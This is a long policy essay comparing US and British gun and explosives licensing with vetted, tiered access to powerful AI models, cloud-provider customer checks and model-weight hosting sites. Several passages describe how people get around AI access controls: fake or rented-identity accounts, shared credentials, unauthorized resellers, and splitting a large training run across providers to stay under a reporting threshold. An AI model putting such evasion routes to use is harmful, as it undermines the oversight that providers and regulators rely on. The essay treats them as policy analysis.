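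When the FBI delays a sale, it has three business days to decide whether the buyer may have the gun. If it hasn't decided by then, federal law lets the dealer hand over the gun anyway. In 2015 the man who murdered nine people at a church in Charleston, South Carolina, got his pistol this way, because an FBI examiner had not found the record of his drug arrest in time. When a disqualifying record turns up after the sale, ATF agents have to retrieve the gun. Since 2022, examiners have had up to ten business days for buyers under 21 if a first search of juvenile records gives them cause to look further.

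The three-day rule stops the government from blocking a lawful sale by not answering. It also means that a missing record favors the buyer. A buyer who is turned down can ask for the reason, have a mistaken record corrected, and sue.

Federal law exempts private sales within a state from these checks, but by 2022 almost half the states required checks for at least some of those sales, according to RAND's *The Gun Laws That Work, and the Gun Laws That Don't* (2022).

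### Explosives permits

ATF vets explosives buyers before any sale. Under the Safe Explosives Act of 2002, an applicant for a license or permit submits fingerprints and a photograph. If the applicant is a company, each "responsible person", meaning anyone with the power to direct its explosives policies, must do the same. Employees who will handle explosives or hold the keys to where they are stored fill in a questionnaire, and ATF checks their backgrounds without fingerprints. The company has 30 days to report a new employee in one of these roles.

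ATF is supposed to decide on a permit application within 90 days. If it misses the deadline, the applicant still has no permit, which is the opposite of the rule for guns. ATF gives rejected applicants its reasons in writing, and they can ask for a hearing and then appeal to a federal appeals court. ATF also has to tell a rejected employee the reasons and how to appeal.

The check on employees matters because they handle the explosives, and a system that vetted only the owner would miss them. But both American systems mainly look for bad records, so they do little to detect someone with a clean record who plans to cause serious harm. The explosives law also doesn't disqualify people for the domestic violence offenses that bar them from having guns.

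### A license that needs a reason

British police have much more discretion. An applicant for a rifle certificate names referees and discloses their own medical history, which the police check with the applicant's doctor. Officers usually interview the applicant at home and look at where the guns will be kept. The applicant needs a good reason for each rifle, such as membership of a target-shooting club or a landowner's permission to shoot deer. The police must also be satisfied that the applicant is fit to have a gun and poses no danger to the public. The certificate lists the rifles and the amount of ammunition its holder may keep, and it lasts five years. The police can revoke it sooner, and the holder can appeal to a court.

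Asking applicants for a reason reveals more about their intent than a database search does, but it depends heavily on the judgment of the person asking. In 2021 Devon and Cornwall Police returned a shotgun and certificate to a man in Plymouth after seizing them over an assault. Weeks later he killed five people with the gun. Shotgun applicants face a looser test than rifle applicants, but the police already knew about the assault and would not have learned more from extra questions on a form.

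Canada also licenses gun owners individually, and *Good Guys With Guns?* (2026) compares license holding with gun deaths across its provinces. The results suggest that being legally able to acquire a gun may not affect deaths. This could be because the licensing process screens people well, or because licensed owners were never much of a risk to begin with. *Good Guys With Guns?* also notes that its margins of error are probably too narrow because there are so few provinces.

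### Connecticut, Missouri and the disputed estimates

The best-known evidence on permits comes from two American states that changed their laws in opposite directions. In 1995 Connecticut began requiring handgun buyers to get a permit, which involved a background check and eight hours of safety training. In 2007 Missouri repealed its law requiring handgun buyers to get a permit from the sheriff.

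A team at Johns Hopkins University compared Connecticut with a "synthetic" Connecticut, a mix of other states weighted to match its homicide rate before the law. If the real state then has fewer homicides than the mix, the law may be the reason. The team drew on a pool of 39 states and estimated that gun homicides through 2005 were 40% lower than they would have been without the law, according to the review *Synthetic Control Methodology for Examining Firearm Policy*. A more conventional comparison by the same researchers found a smaller reduction.

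The gun industry's trade association, NSSF, objected at once in *Weak Bloomberg Study Draws Unfounded Conclusions* (2015), accusing the researchers of picking convenient years and variables. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2015) made a more useful criticism. He thought the estimate was too high and endorsed a reader's point about Connecticut's ties to New York City, where homicides fell from 1,177 in 1995 to 539 in 2005. If whatever made New York safer also made Connecticut safer, the estimate would attribute that improvement to the permit law. The comparison also depends on what was happening in Rhode Island, which made up most of the synthetic state.

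The criticism about the choice of years can be tested with later data. *Purchaser licensing, point-of-sale background check laws, and firearm homicide and suicide*, by McCourt, Crifasi and colleagues, used data through 2017, and the estimated reduction in Connecticut's gun homicides shrank to 28%. The paper also estimated that gun homicides rose 47% after Missouri repealed its permit law. It found no consistent effect in Maryland and Pennsylvania, which had extended background checks at the point of sale without requiring a permit.

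They also estimated that killings without guns rose by 18% in Missouri, which should make readers wary of the 47%. A handgun permit law can hardly explain that rise, so something else was probably making the state more violent at the same time.

Hasegawa, Webster and Small (2019) had already tried to deal with this kind of problem in *Bracketing in the Comparative Interrupted Time-Series Design*. Suppose a recession pushes up homicides most in states that are already violent. Comparing Missouri with safer states would then exaggerate the effect of the repeal, and comparing it with more violent ones would understate it. The researchers made both comparisons and treated the results as limits on the true effect. The estimates were 0.9 and 1.3 extra gun homicides a year per 100,000 people, an increase of 17% to 27%. In a state of about six million people, that means 54 to 78 more deaths a year.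 The method fails if something else that affected homicides happened only in Missouri, and the state also widened its self-defense law in 2007.

So the estimated effects have shrunk but not disappeared. The three studies are also not independent, since Daniel Webster of Johns Hopkins worked on all of them. *Universal Background Checks, Permit Requirements, and Firearm Homicide Rates*, which covers many states, also found fewer gun homicides in states that require permits. It warns that the cause could run the other way, if states where homicide is already low or falling are the ones that pass permit laws.

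The research organization RAND has reviewed this literature since 2016. The final scheduled edition (RAND, 2026), published in January, covers 207 studies, up from 67 in the first, and RAND is now more confident than before that permit laws may reduce homicides. *What 30 years of US gun policy research actually reveals* (Napoletano, 2026) lists the ratings, which measure the strength of the evidence, not the size of the effect. RAND finds "moderate" evidence that dealer checks reduce gun homicides and that extending checks to private sales reduces homicides overall. As recently as 2022, it described the effects of private-sale checks as not yet well established. The evidence for permit laws is only "limited", and very few states have adopted or repealed one in the years that researchers can study.

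If permits do work better than background checks in the shop, the most likely reason is that buyers have to apply in person at a police station. Someone who would lie to a shop assistant to buy a gun for a friend with a criminal record may not be willing to lie to a sheriff.

### Straw purchases

A straw purchaser passes the background check because it covers only the buyer's identity and past record, and the only problem with the sale is that the buyer will transfer the gun to someone else.

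Gun buyers must state on the purchase form that they are buying for themselves. In 2009 Bruce Abramski, a former police officer in Virginia, ticked that box while buying a Glock for his uncle, hoping to get a police discount. The uncle could legally own a gun and later passed a background check. The Supreme Court still upheld Abramski's conviction, by 5 votes to 4, in *Abramski v. United States* (2014). The sale would have been legal if Abramski had bought the pistol as a gift. No database distinguishes the two purchases, and a dealer could tell them apart only by knowing that the uncle was paying.

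About two in five of the gun trafficking cases that ATF investigated from 2017 to 2021 involved straw purchasing. Congress made it a separate federal crime in 2022, punishable by up to 15 years in prison. Before that, prosecutors mostly had to charge people with lying on paperwork. The heavier penalty may deter some buyers, but police still find most straw purchases after the gun turns up somewhere it shouldn't be.

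### Vetted access to AI models

The same problem is clearer in security work. People hired to break into a company's network use the same techniques as criminals who want to rob it. The difference is the company's consent, which an AI model can't verify from a request for help.

Anthropic at first chose the users of Claude Mythos Preview itself, a model it considered too risky for general release. In April 2026 it started Project Glasswing, which let selected organizations use the model to look for flaws in important software. The members included Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and Nvidia, plus about 40 organizations that build or maintain critical software (Fortune, 2026). By early June the first members had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic was adding about 150 organizations, each of which had to meet security requirements (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

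A week later Anthropic split one model into two products. The general public got Claude Fable 5, which routes certain requests about hacking and biology to a weaker model. Approved organizations got Mythos 5, the same model with some of those safeguards lifted. A Mythos customer therefore gets extra permissions on an account, which Anthropic can revoke, whereas the buyer of a machine gun gets a more dangerous object.

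The line between the two has since moved. With version 5.1, in September, Anthropic began letting Fable users look for software vulnerabilities, but not write code to exploit them, according to its *Made with Fable 5.1*. It said the change, along with better filters, would mean about 60% fewer interruptions for programmers. In October it opened a wider route to the less restricted models, with three tiers, according to its *Cyber Verification Program*.

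| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work allowed | Studying malware, confirming flaws | Authorized break-in tests, writing exploits | High-risk tests of systems such as power grids |
| Who may apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations | Organizations |
| Who decides | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic, working with the US government |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
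| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

For the lowest tier, individuals show a passport or similar document and describe their security work, and they may have to take a live selfie. Organizations give their registration details. The middle tier is closer to an explosives license. The organization must attest that it runs background checks, and a testing firm must show evidence that it does this work, such as an accreditation or public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm can instead show a year-old business registration, two certified testers and a recent piece of client work. In-house teams must promise that someone with authority over the target approves each test in advance, and this relies on their word, like the box on the gun form.

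OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* described similar tiers of access in mid-2026. Ordinary users got GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards, verified defenders got it with fewer interruptions, and a smaller group got a special version for penetration testing. OpenAI considers the applicant's identity, the risk, the intended use and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". The last criterion goes further than the British police's good-reason test, because OpenAI could turn down an honest applicant for not being useful enough.

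### Access for biologists

OpenAI and Anthropic also vet life scientists. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* is for organizations whose research fits their institutional mission. These organizations must have someone responsible for handling insider threats and must report suspected misuse within 24 hours. Anthropic developed its biology program with the US government.

Biosecurity specialists have proposed similar vetting for users of biological design tools, which are programs that design proteins or other molecules. A law could require a user to belong to a recognized laboratory and have a supervisor, a legitimate project and a clean record. An alternative is an AI license similar to a driver's license, which anyone could get by passing a short course. This might prevent accidents, but it would do little to stop deliberate misuse, since people who intend harm could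 pass the course too.

The harder problem is that many design tools are free to download. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on protein design, it gave the model open-source tools, and nearly half of the resulting designs worked, compared with a typical 10 to 15%. A license to use the hosted model would not cover those tools, and a license for the tools would come too late for the copies laboratories already have.

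### Watching use and withdrawing access

Initial checks on users of hosted models are imperfect, but the provider can keep watching customers after the sale, which gun dealers can't do. This is probably the strongest argument for vetting those users. Anthropic keeps Mythos conversations for 30 days by default to monitor them for misuse. If a supposed defender starts attacking a hospital, the company can close the account that day, without having to find and seize anything. But it can't take back an attack program the model has already written.

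Monitoring also makes straw purchases harder to hide. OpenAI bans approved customers from sharing their credentials or selling access, and requires them to report suspected unauthorized use immediately. In its upper tiers, Anthropic limits the number of users and has turned off the long-lived software keys that are easiest to share. It will extend the key ban to the lowest tier on December 15, 2026. It also requires customers to get separate approval before using the model on behalf of clients.

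These rules don't eliminate the problem. An approved employee can enter questions for someone else, and the account will look normal if the questions do. Anthropic says that outside the vetted programs, people copy its models' abilities through thousands of fake accounts. Each one might look like an ordinary customer. A passport check would make these accounts more expensive to create, but people can rent out their identities, much as straw purchasers with clean records buy guns for other people.

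Monitoring AI customers intrudes on privacy much more than checking gun buyers does. The FBI has to destroy identifying information about an approved gun buyer within 24 hours. Anthropic's monitoring keeps all of a customer's requests for a month, and in security work those may include unrepaired flaws in a client's network, which would be valuable to a thief. To reduce this risk, Anthropic plans to store the data in the customer's own cloud account and run automatic checks there. By default, the customer's staff would then review anything suspicious. This protects secrets well, but it leaves the customer to investigate itself when the customer is the suspect.

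Verification also requires applicants to give up some privacy. An outside company called Persona, rather than Anthropic, holds their ID and selfie. Some legitimate researchers work under pseudonyms, and this may be enough to keep them from applying.

### Refusals and exclusion

Independent researchers can apply to Anthropic's lowest tier, but they are not eligible for the tier for writing exploits, however skilled they are. A small firm can qualify for that tier if it has been registered for a year. This is a reasonable way to find accountable users, but it excludes many talented people, since much security research comes from individuals.

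A mistaken refusal is also hard to correct. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher at a large company describes passing the identity check and still being turned down. Support staff said they had no way to escalate the case. Anthropic, by contrast, had approved the same person instantly. We can't tell from one complaint how common such errors are.

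Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days. Neither company's terms provide for a hearing or an outside reviewer, and both companies can withdraw access at their "sole discretion", although Anthropic ties this to activity that violates its policies. A software tester who is refused access therefore has fewer rights than someone who is refused permission to buy dynamite. This is not surprising, since private companies may normally choose their customers, but it becomes harder to justify if the government helps make the decision or if a defender needs the best model to do the job.

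Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes selective access as a new source of power over the security industry. Anthropic has a clear conflict of interest. Its own scanning product, Claude Security, runs on Mythos, but it does not yet accept applications from outside companies whose products would let customers give the model instructions. That restriction has a good safety reason, because nobody has vetted those customers, but it also protects Anthropic's product. An outside appeals body could separate safety motives from commercial ones better than Anthropic can.

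### Open-weight substitutes

Even a perfect vetting program can't stop rejected applicants from using open models. Anyone can run Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, which is still strong at hacking despite Moonshot's filtering, on their own machine without approval and without a provider seeing their questions. As open models improve, honest researchers who can't get approved have more reason to use them too, and providers then monitor mainly the people who were willing to accept it.

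Vetting is still useful. If the best open models are about six months behind the closed ones, restricting a new model gives defenders roughly that long to use it before attackers have something similar. Project Glasswing's first members found 10,000 flaws in about two months. But the head start is worth much less if hospitals and water companies take a year to install the fixes.

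## Licensing dealers and other intermediaries

In the United States, gun dealers run the checks on buyers. The country has about 52,000 licensed gun dealers and pawnbrokers and tens of millions of gun owners, so ATF can monitor sellers far more easily than buyers. A dealer also has a fixed address, meets the customer, can refuse a sale and has a business to lose.

The advantage shrinks if too many people get licenses. In the early 1990s a dealer's license cost $10 a year, and many people got one only to buy guns for themselves across state lines at wholesale prices. ATF's *Commerce in Firearms in the United States* (2000) reports 284,117 license holders in 1992, a number that strained the agency's inspectors. Congress then raised the fee and made applicants certify more about their business. By 1999 the number had fallen to 103,942. Even so, 31% of retail dealers in 1998 had not sold a gun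 in the previous year.

### Gun dealers and explosives dealers

An applicant for a gun dealer's license must be at least 21, have business premises and pass a background check. ATF rarely refuses a license: only 14 of the 8,562 inspections of applicants listed in its *Facts and Figures for Fiscal Year 2025* ended in a denial, though another 2,201 applicants gave up or withdrew. ProPublica describes an inspector in Baltimore who objected to an applicant's plan to sell guns from a downtown apartment. A supervisor told the inspector to approve the application because the applicant was a citizen and had passed the check.

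Dealers must keep a record book of every gun that comes in and goes out. They generally may not hand a gun to an unlicensed buyer without also recording the sale on ATF's Form 4473, on which buyers swear that they are eligible (Federal Register, 2026). Dealers must keep these forms until they go out of business, although ATF proposed in 2026 to shorten that to 20 or 30 years. A dealer who sells one person two or more handguns within five business days must report the sales to ATF and the local police, since traffickers often buy in bulk. ATF may inspect a dealer's records once a year without a warrant or specific suspicion.

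Most violations concern this paperwork. In fiscal 2025 (October 2024 to September 2025), ATF counted 40,763 violations involving the record book and 6,608 involving multiple-sale reports.

Like gun dealers, explosives dealers must keep records and admit inspectors, but several of their rules are stricter. They may generally sell only to someone who already holds a license or permit. They must record a daily summary of what went into and out of each magazine, or storage building. ATF must inspect that storage at least once every three years, whereas it may go a decade without inspecting a gun shop.

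Explosives and firearms licensing also differ on employee checks. ATF checks everyone who handles explosives for a living, but gun shops can decide whether to check their employees. From November 27, 2026, a new FBI rule allows shops to check employees through the federal system they use for customers, which they could not do before (Parsons, 2026, *FBI Finalizes Rule for Gun Shop Employee Background Checks*).

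| Fiscal 2025 | Guns | Explosives |
|---|---|---|
| License or permit holders | 127,739, including 49,984 collectors | 8,955 |
| Compliance inspections | 8,472 | 3,304 |
| No violations | 54% | 83% |
| Warning letter or meeting | 14% | 5% |
| License surrendered or business closed | 10% | 10% |
| Inspector recommended revocation | 83 cases (1%) | 6 cases (0.2%) |

Excluding collectors, who may not deal in guns, about 77,800 businesses hold gun licenses. At its 2025 pace, ATF would visit each of them every nine years on average, and each explosives business about every two years and eight months. The explosives trade has a much cleaner record, but a busy gun shop also has more chances to make mistakes because it fills in far more forms.

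### Zero tolerance and its repeal

ATF used to answer most violations with reprimands and plans for improvement. In June 2021 the Biden administration announced a policy soon known as "zero tolerance". According to *Gun Shops Stripped of Licenses Are Back in Business Under Trump*, an article on The Smoking Gun, a site run by the gun-control group Everytown, ATF was now supposed to revoke a dealer's license for certain willful violations, including selling a gun without a background check, selling to a prohibited person, falsifying sales records, turning away an inspector and ignoring a trace request.

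License revocations rose from 88 in fiscal 2022 to 157 in 2023 and 195 in 2024, according to The Outdoor Wire's *ATF ‘Zero-Tolerance’ Report Shows Imperative of Trump’s Decision to Ditch Policy*, which takes the industry's side. The 2024 figure was only about 2% of inspections, but Just Security calls that the highest rate in nearly 20 years. Dealers could appeal within ATF and then in federal court.

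Several dealers told ProPublica that they had lost their licenses over clerical mistakes. One had mixed up an Amish customer's name, and another had filled in forms for elderly customers with shaky hands. A retired ATF agent worried that frightened dealers would stop telling the agency about suspicious buyers. Losing those tips would matter because a dealer may be the only person who notices that a customer is buying for someone else.

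The Trump administration announced the repeal in April 2025. Lynch (2025), in *US Justice Department repeals Biden-era 'zero tolerance' policy for gun dealers*, reported that the industry's trade association said the policy had "throttled small businesses", while the gun-control group Giffords predicted more crime. A month later ATF adopted a new policy, which its *Protecting Second Amendment Rights* describes as fairer to dealers whose violations do not affect public safety.

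The 83 revocations recommended in fiscal 2025 include about half a year under the old policy. The Smoking Gun's *Trump Has Reversed ATF’s Gun Trafficking Crackdown* reports a separate ProPublica count that fell more steeply, from 183 in 2024 to 56 in 2025. The administration also invited dealers who had lost their licenses to apply again. In Arizona, a federal judge had found that a shop "purposefully disregarded" the rules after four inspections in five years. ATF refused a co-owner's application for a new license in 2024 but granted one in July 2025. About 125 of some 800 inspectors took early retirement, and ATF told inspectors to spend at least six hours a week on immigration work.

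We can't tell yet whether the repeal has led to more shootings. Homicides kept falling in 2025, but trafficked guns can take up to three years to turn up at a crime scene.

ATF also revokes licenses for broken rules rather than for harm. A shop in Raleigh, North Carolina, sold a pistol that someone used six days later to kill a man in Connecticut. ATF revoked the shop's license, but for an earlier sale to an 18-year-old, which the owner says he had reported himself. A dealer who sells to a straw purchaser may have broken no rule if the paperwork is in order and nothing looks wrong.

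### A few dealers and most of the traced guns

ATF's best-known finding about dealers, from its 2000 report, is that most guns traced to active dealers came from a small share of them. In 1998 police used sales records to trace 55,990 guns to dealers who were still in business. About 86% of dealers had no traces that year, while 1,020 dealers, or 1.2%, had ten or more each and together accounted for 57% of the guns.

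Chance can't explain why 1.2% of dealers had ten or more traces each. If the traces had fallen at random on the 83,272 dealers, each would have had 0.67 on average, and almost certainly none would have reached ten. Sales volume could explain much of the concentration, but ATF published the traces without each dealer's sales. A shop that sells 5,000 guns a year and has 10 of them traced would be in the 1.2%, even though only 0.2% of its guns were traced. A shop that sells 200 and has 8 traced would not be, although its rate of 4% is twenty times as high.

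Many guns may also be traced to a shop because it is near a violent city, sells cheap pistols or suffers burglaries. ATF warned that a trace doesn't prove wrongdoing. In 648 trafficking investigations involving young people, it found straw purchasers in 51%, thefts from dealers in 21% and trafficking by dealers in only 6%. These percentages count investigations rather than guns, though, and one crooked dealer can supply many guns. The tracing data were also incomplete, because only about 60% of requests led to a dealer.

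The list is still very useful for deciding where to send inspectors. At its 2025 pace, ATF could visit 1,020 dealers in less than two months. There is some evidence that changing one shop's practices can affect a whole city. In 1999, a Milwaukee dealer with an unusually large number of traces stopped selling small, cheap handguns. Daniel Webster of Johns Hopkins and two colleagues found in 2006 that Milwaukee police then recovered 44% fewer newly sold guns. Apparently many of the shop's customers did not simply switch to another dealer.

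### The gun trade's protection from lawsuits

In most trades, the fear of lawsuits makes sellers careful even when no inspector is around. Around 2000, dozens of American cities sued gun makers and dealers over the cost of shootings. Congress stopped most of these cases with the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act of 2005, which bars civil suits against makers and sellers of guns and ammunition over crimes others commit with their products.

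Victims can still sue over a defective gun, or over a sale to someone the dealer should have known was likely to misuse it. They can also sue a company that knowingly broke a law on selling or marketing guns, if the violation led to the harm. In 2015 a Milwaukee jury ordered Badger Guns to pay nearly $6 million to two police officers whom a teenager had shot with a pistol the store had sold to a straw buyer. These exceptions are narrower for companies further up the supply chain. Mexico sued American gun makers for continuing to supply dealers whose guns regularly reached the drug cartels. In 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously threw the case out, holding that a gun maker does not help dealers break the law merely by knowing that some of them do.

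Supporters of the act argue that a company shouldn't have to pay for a stranger's crime, and that the cities that sued wanted juries to give them what legislatures had refused. The first argument is fair when a dealer had no way of knowing about the crime. But the act also removes most of a dealer's reason to do more than the rules require. A dealer who avoids asking why a customer is back for a third pistol mainly risks losing the license, and the average dealer can expect an inspection about once a decade. A manufacturer has even less reason to stop supplying a shop whose guns have been traced in hundreds of criminal investigations. Explosives dealers face stricter rules and have no such protection from lawsuits.

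### The intermediaries in AI

AI has at least four kinds of business that stand between a dangerous capability and the person who wants it.

| Intermediary | How many | What it can see | Ways around it | Cost of losing a license |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gun dealer | About 52,000, with pawnbrokers | The buyer, an ID and the guns | Private sellers, straw purchasers | The dealer's business |
| Cloud provider | A few giants and many small firms | Payment, number of chips, hours of use | Foreign providers, several accounts | For a giant, services that banks and hospitals need |
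| Reseller of hosted access | A few large firms, an unknown number of small ones | Accounts and often the requests | Other resellers | Little for a small firm that can reopen |
| Chip distributor | Some large server makers and many resellers | Size of the order, delivery address | Shell companies, foreign distributors | Supply of the best chips |
| Site that hosts weights | A few large ones | The file, the uploader, sometimes the downloader | Any other copy | A library of mostly harmless models |

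Proposals for AI licensing often rely on the first of these, the cloud provider, for enforcement. In Avin's *AI Regulation*, a flowchart of how a national licensing system might work, the cloud provider turns away any developer on a sanctions list before training begins. Avin admits that the scheme would not deal with unknown, well-funded wrongdoers.

### Customer checks by cloud providers

In January 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that runs export controls, proposed a version of this for companies that rent out computing on which customers run their own software. In the draft rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), BIS complained that foreign hackers rent American servers, use them for an attack and quickly move to new ones, and that some rent through foreign resellers who may not know who their customers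 are.

Under the proposal reproduced in AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), a cloud provider would first find out whether the customer, and anyone who controls it or owns at least a quarter of it, is American. If they all are, the checks end there. The provider would collect a foreign customer's name, address, means of payment, email address, phone number and IP addresses. It would have to verify the customer's identity before opening the account and keep the records for two years after the account closes or goes out of use. Foreign resellers would have to do the same. Providers would also have to report any foreign customer who trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks.

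Apart from those reports, the draft mostly dealt with who customers are, as the American gun check does. It didn't require customers to give a good reason, which the British police would require.

BIS estimated that the rule would cost between $270,672 and $171.7 million. The range is so wide largely because BIS did not know how many companies the rule would cover. It couldn't estimate the number of foreign resellers because providers keep that information secret. ATF, by contrast, knows that 252 American businesses are licensed to deal only in black powder. A government that wanted to license AI intermediaries would first have to make a list of them.

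The objections to the draft rule resemble those in gun policy debates. The Institute for Security and Technology's *IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Regulation* warned that foreign hackers would sign up through Americans, or pretend to be Americans, because the rule exempted Americans. It called these customers "strawman subscribers", and they are similar to straw purchasers of guns. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), from a technology think tank, doubted that the checks would have stopped Volt Typhoon, a group of Chinese state hackers who worked through valid accounts. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called customer checks costly and ineffective.

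These critics are probably right about governments and well-funded gangs, but they are less convincing about everyone else, since someone who has to borrow or forge an identity runs a risk that an anonymous customer with a credit card does not. The Institute for Security and Technology preferred an alternative in the same draft, which would let a provider skip the identity checks if it ran an approved program for detecting and deterring abuse. This makes better use of what the provider can observe after the sale. It can tell when a customer is using thousands of chips at once in the pattern typical of training, though usually not what the model is for.

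Customers can also split their orders. Suppose BIS had required a report for any training run above 10^26 FLOP. A customer with 30,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would reach that threshold in about 96 days. The customer could train for 32 days with one provider, save the unfinished model, and continue with a second provider and then a third. Each provider would see a run of about 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which it would not have to report. A gun buyer can avoid the multiple-sale report the same way, by buying one pistol at each of three shops. But renting 30,000 chips for 32 days costs about $46 million at $2 per chip per hour, and a provider can afford to look closely at any customer who spends that much. No provider would notice a customer who only wants to fine-tune an open model, which takes a few chips for a few hours.

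Going abroad is simpler still, because the draft could not bind foreign providers, as CSET's *Comment on BIS Request for Comment* pointed out. The Georgetown University research center therefore wanted the United States to agree on common checks with its allies. BIS has since addressed part of this problem with a November 2026 rule that requires licenses for data centers that provide significant computing to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

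The customer checks seem to have stalled. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists them as proposed but not enacted, in an entry based on a March 2025 copy of the rule. The draft rested on two executive orders. President Trump revoked one of them, Biden's 2023 order on AI, in January 2025, which removed the basis for the reports on AI training. The identity checks rest on the other order, which Trump signed on the last full day of his first term. A draft House bill of January 2026, *To require know your customer rules for United States cloud computing companies* (2026), would put identity checks into law. That same month, the House voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS require licenses for the remote use of controlled chips. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) notes that BIS did not then regard renting out computing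 as an export. The act then went to a Senate committee, according to Latham & Watkins.

Under a licensing law for cloud providers, the threat of revoking a large provider's license might also not be credible. If ATF closes a gun shop, its customers can go to another one. But Amazon, Microsoft and Google together have well over half of the world's cloud market, and no regulator would shut down the servers of banks and hospitals because Amazon failed to verify a customer. Fines, or a ban on serving particular customers, would be more realistic. A regulator could revoke a small provider's license without much disruption, and customers with something to hide are more likely to use small providers.

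### Resellers and chip distributors

Developers of closed models sell partly through other companies. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer Anthropic's models on their own platforms, and smaller firms pass customers' requests on to many different developers. The developer may not know who the final user is, just as a gun maker doesn't know who buys from the shop. But it can make resellers check their customers and cut off a careless reseller the same day. Gun makers could do much the same with careless dealers, but the legal protection they have under the 2005 act gives them little reason to. AI developers have no comparable protection.

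Unauthorized resellers are harder to control. In China, where Anthropic and OpenAI do not offer their models, some services sell access through large numbers of accounts opened under false names. These services have no license to revoke, and when a developer closes their accounts, they open more.

Chip distributors are closer to gun dealers because they sell physical goods. Nvidia sells many of its data center chips through server makers and distributors, who can notice when a company with no known data center orders a thousand servers. They can't see where the servers go after delivery, and smugglers take advantage of that. Multiple-sale reports might work better for chips than for guns. A gun dealer reports only when one customer buys several guns at the same shop, so a careful buyer can avoid a report by using different shops. If every chip distributor reported every large order to one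 office, that office could add up the orders and identify a buyer who had split a purchase among distributors.

### Sites that host model weights

MacCarthy argues that most people get open weights from a public platform. The best known is Hugging Face, an American company, and there are a few similar sites, such as Alibaba's ModelScope in China. This seems to make oversight easier, because a regulator would have a handful of platforms to license rather than 52,000 dealers. Hugging Face knows which account uploaded a file, and it lets developers restrict a model to users who give their names and accept conditions. However, anyone can download most models without an account.

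A gun dealer controls every sale because the dealer has the guns, but a hosting site controls only the copies that people get from it. Anyone who has downloaded a model can distribute it with file-sharing software, as happened with LLaMA. Developers can also release a model without a hosting site, as the French company Mistral did in 2023 by posting a file-sharing link on social media.

Something like a private revocation has already happened. In May 2025, after pressure from payment companies, Civitai, a site for image-generating models, banned models made to imitate real people. Many of these models were used for fake pornography. Users had saved copies, and two months later the news site 404 Media reported that they had uploaded more than 5,000 of the models to Hugging Face. Hugging Face could remove them too, and each move to a new site presumably loses some casual users, but the models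 would still exist.

Recognizing a banned model can also be difficult. A site can easily block an exact copy of a file, but users routinely compress popular models, fine-tune them or merge them with others, and each version is a different file. Someone at the site would have to decide whether each version was still the banned model.

A license for hosting sites would be more useful for controlling altered models, including those with the safeguards removed, than for controlling the originals. Large developers such as Moonshot and Mistral publish under their own names, so a government that can reach them doesn't need to go through the site. People who alter models are often anonymous, and the site may be the only identifiable business involved. A license could require the site to verify people who upload powerful models, take down banned models quickly and keep them out of its search results.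 These rules would probably keep many impulsive or unskilled people away from the most dangerous models.

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 generally prevents courts from treating a website as the publisher of what its users post. Courts have not settled whether this protects American sites that host model weights. If it does, a hosting site would face about as little risk from victims' lawsuits as a gun shop, without the inspections that gun shops face. Congress could make the protection depend on the site's checks, but a site in China would not need the protection, and the strongest open-weight models come from there.

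## Approval before each transfer, and the export of model weights

A dealer can sell an ordinary rifle once the buyer passes a background check. To sell a machine gun, the dealer also needs the federal government to approve the transfer of that particular gun to that buyer. In January 2025 the United States adopted a similar requirement for sending the weights of the most powerful closed AI models abroad, then dropped it before companies had to comply. China proposed its own version in October 2026.

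### How a machine gun changes hands

The National Firearms Act, as set out in the United States Code's *Machine Guns, Destructive Devices, and Certain Other Firearms* (2011), requires the seller to file an application that identifies the gun, the seller and the buyer. An individual buyer must supply fingerprints and a photograph. The seller owes the $200 tax, though the buyer usually covers it, and a stamp on the application proves payment. ATF must refuse the application if the buyer would break the law by having the gun, so a state ban is enough to stop a sale.

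By approving the transfer, ATF also registers the gun to the buyer. Only then can the buyer take it home. The new owner must keep the proof of registration and show it to the government on request. A sale to someone in another state normally goes through a dealer there, which requires a second application.

Buyers used to wait many months for approval, but electronic applications have shortened the wait considerably. Unlike with ordinary guns, the law sets no deadline after which the sale can go ahead without approval.

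### A tax fixed in dollars

ATF describes the $200 tax as "quite severe" for its time. A Thompson submachine gun, the weapon most associated with gangsters, cost about $200, so the tax roughly doubled the price. But Congress wrote the amount into the law without linking it to inflation.

The US Consumer Price Index averaged 13.4 in 1934 and is now about 335, so prices have risen 25-fold. Today's $200 tax is worth $8 in 1934 dollars.

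| Year | Price index | Value of the $200 tax in 1934 dollars | Tax needed to match the 1934 burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1934 | 13.4 | $200 | $200 |
| 1968 | 34.8 | $77 | $519 |
| 1986 | 109.6 | $24 | $1,636 |
| 2026 | about 335 | $8 | about $5,000 |

The tax had lost 88% of its real value by 1986 and has now lost 96%. Incomes rose faster than prices, so the tax shrank even more as a share of a buyer's income. Congress never raised it for machine guns and recently cut it to zero for silencers.

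An AI law could avoid this by linking its fees to inflation. Training compute thresholds are harder to keep up to date because better training methods keep reducing the compute needed for a given capability.

### The freeze of 1986

By the 1980s, the tax was a minor obstacle for anyone who could pass the checks. The 1986 law added a much bigger one by closing the registry to new civilian machine guns. Manufacturers had a few weeks between the House vote for the ban in April and President Reagan's signature on May 19, and they used the time to register as many guns and conversion parts as they could.

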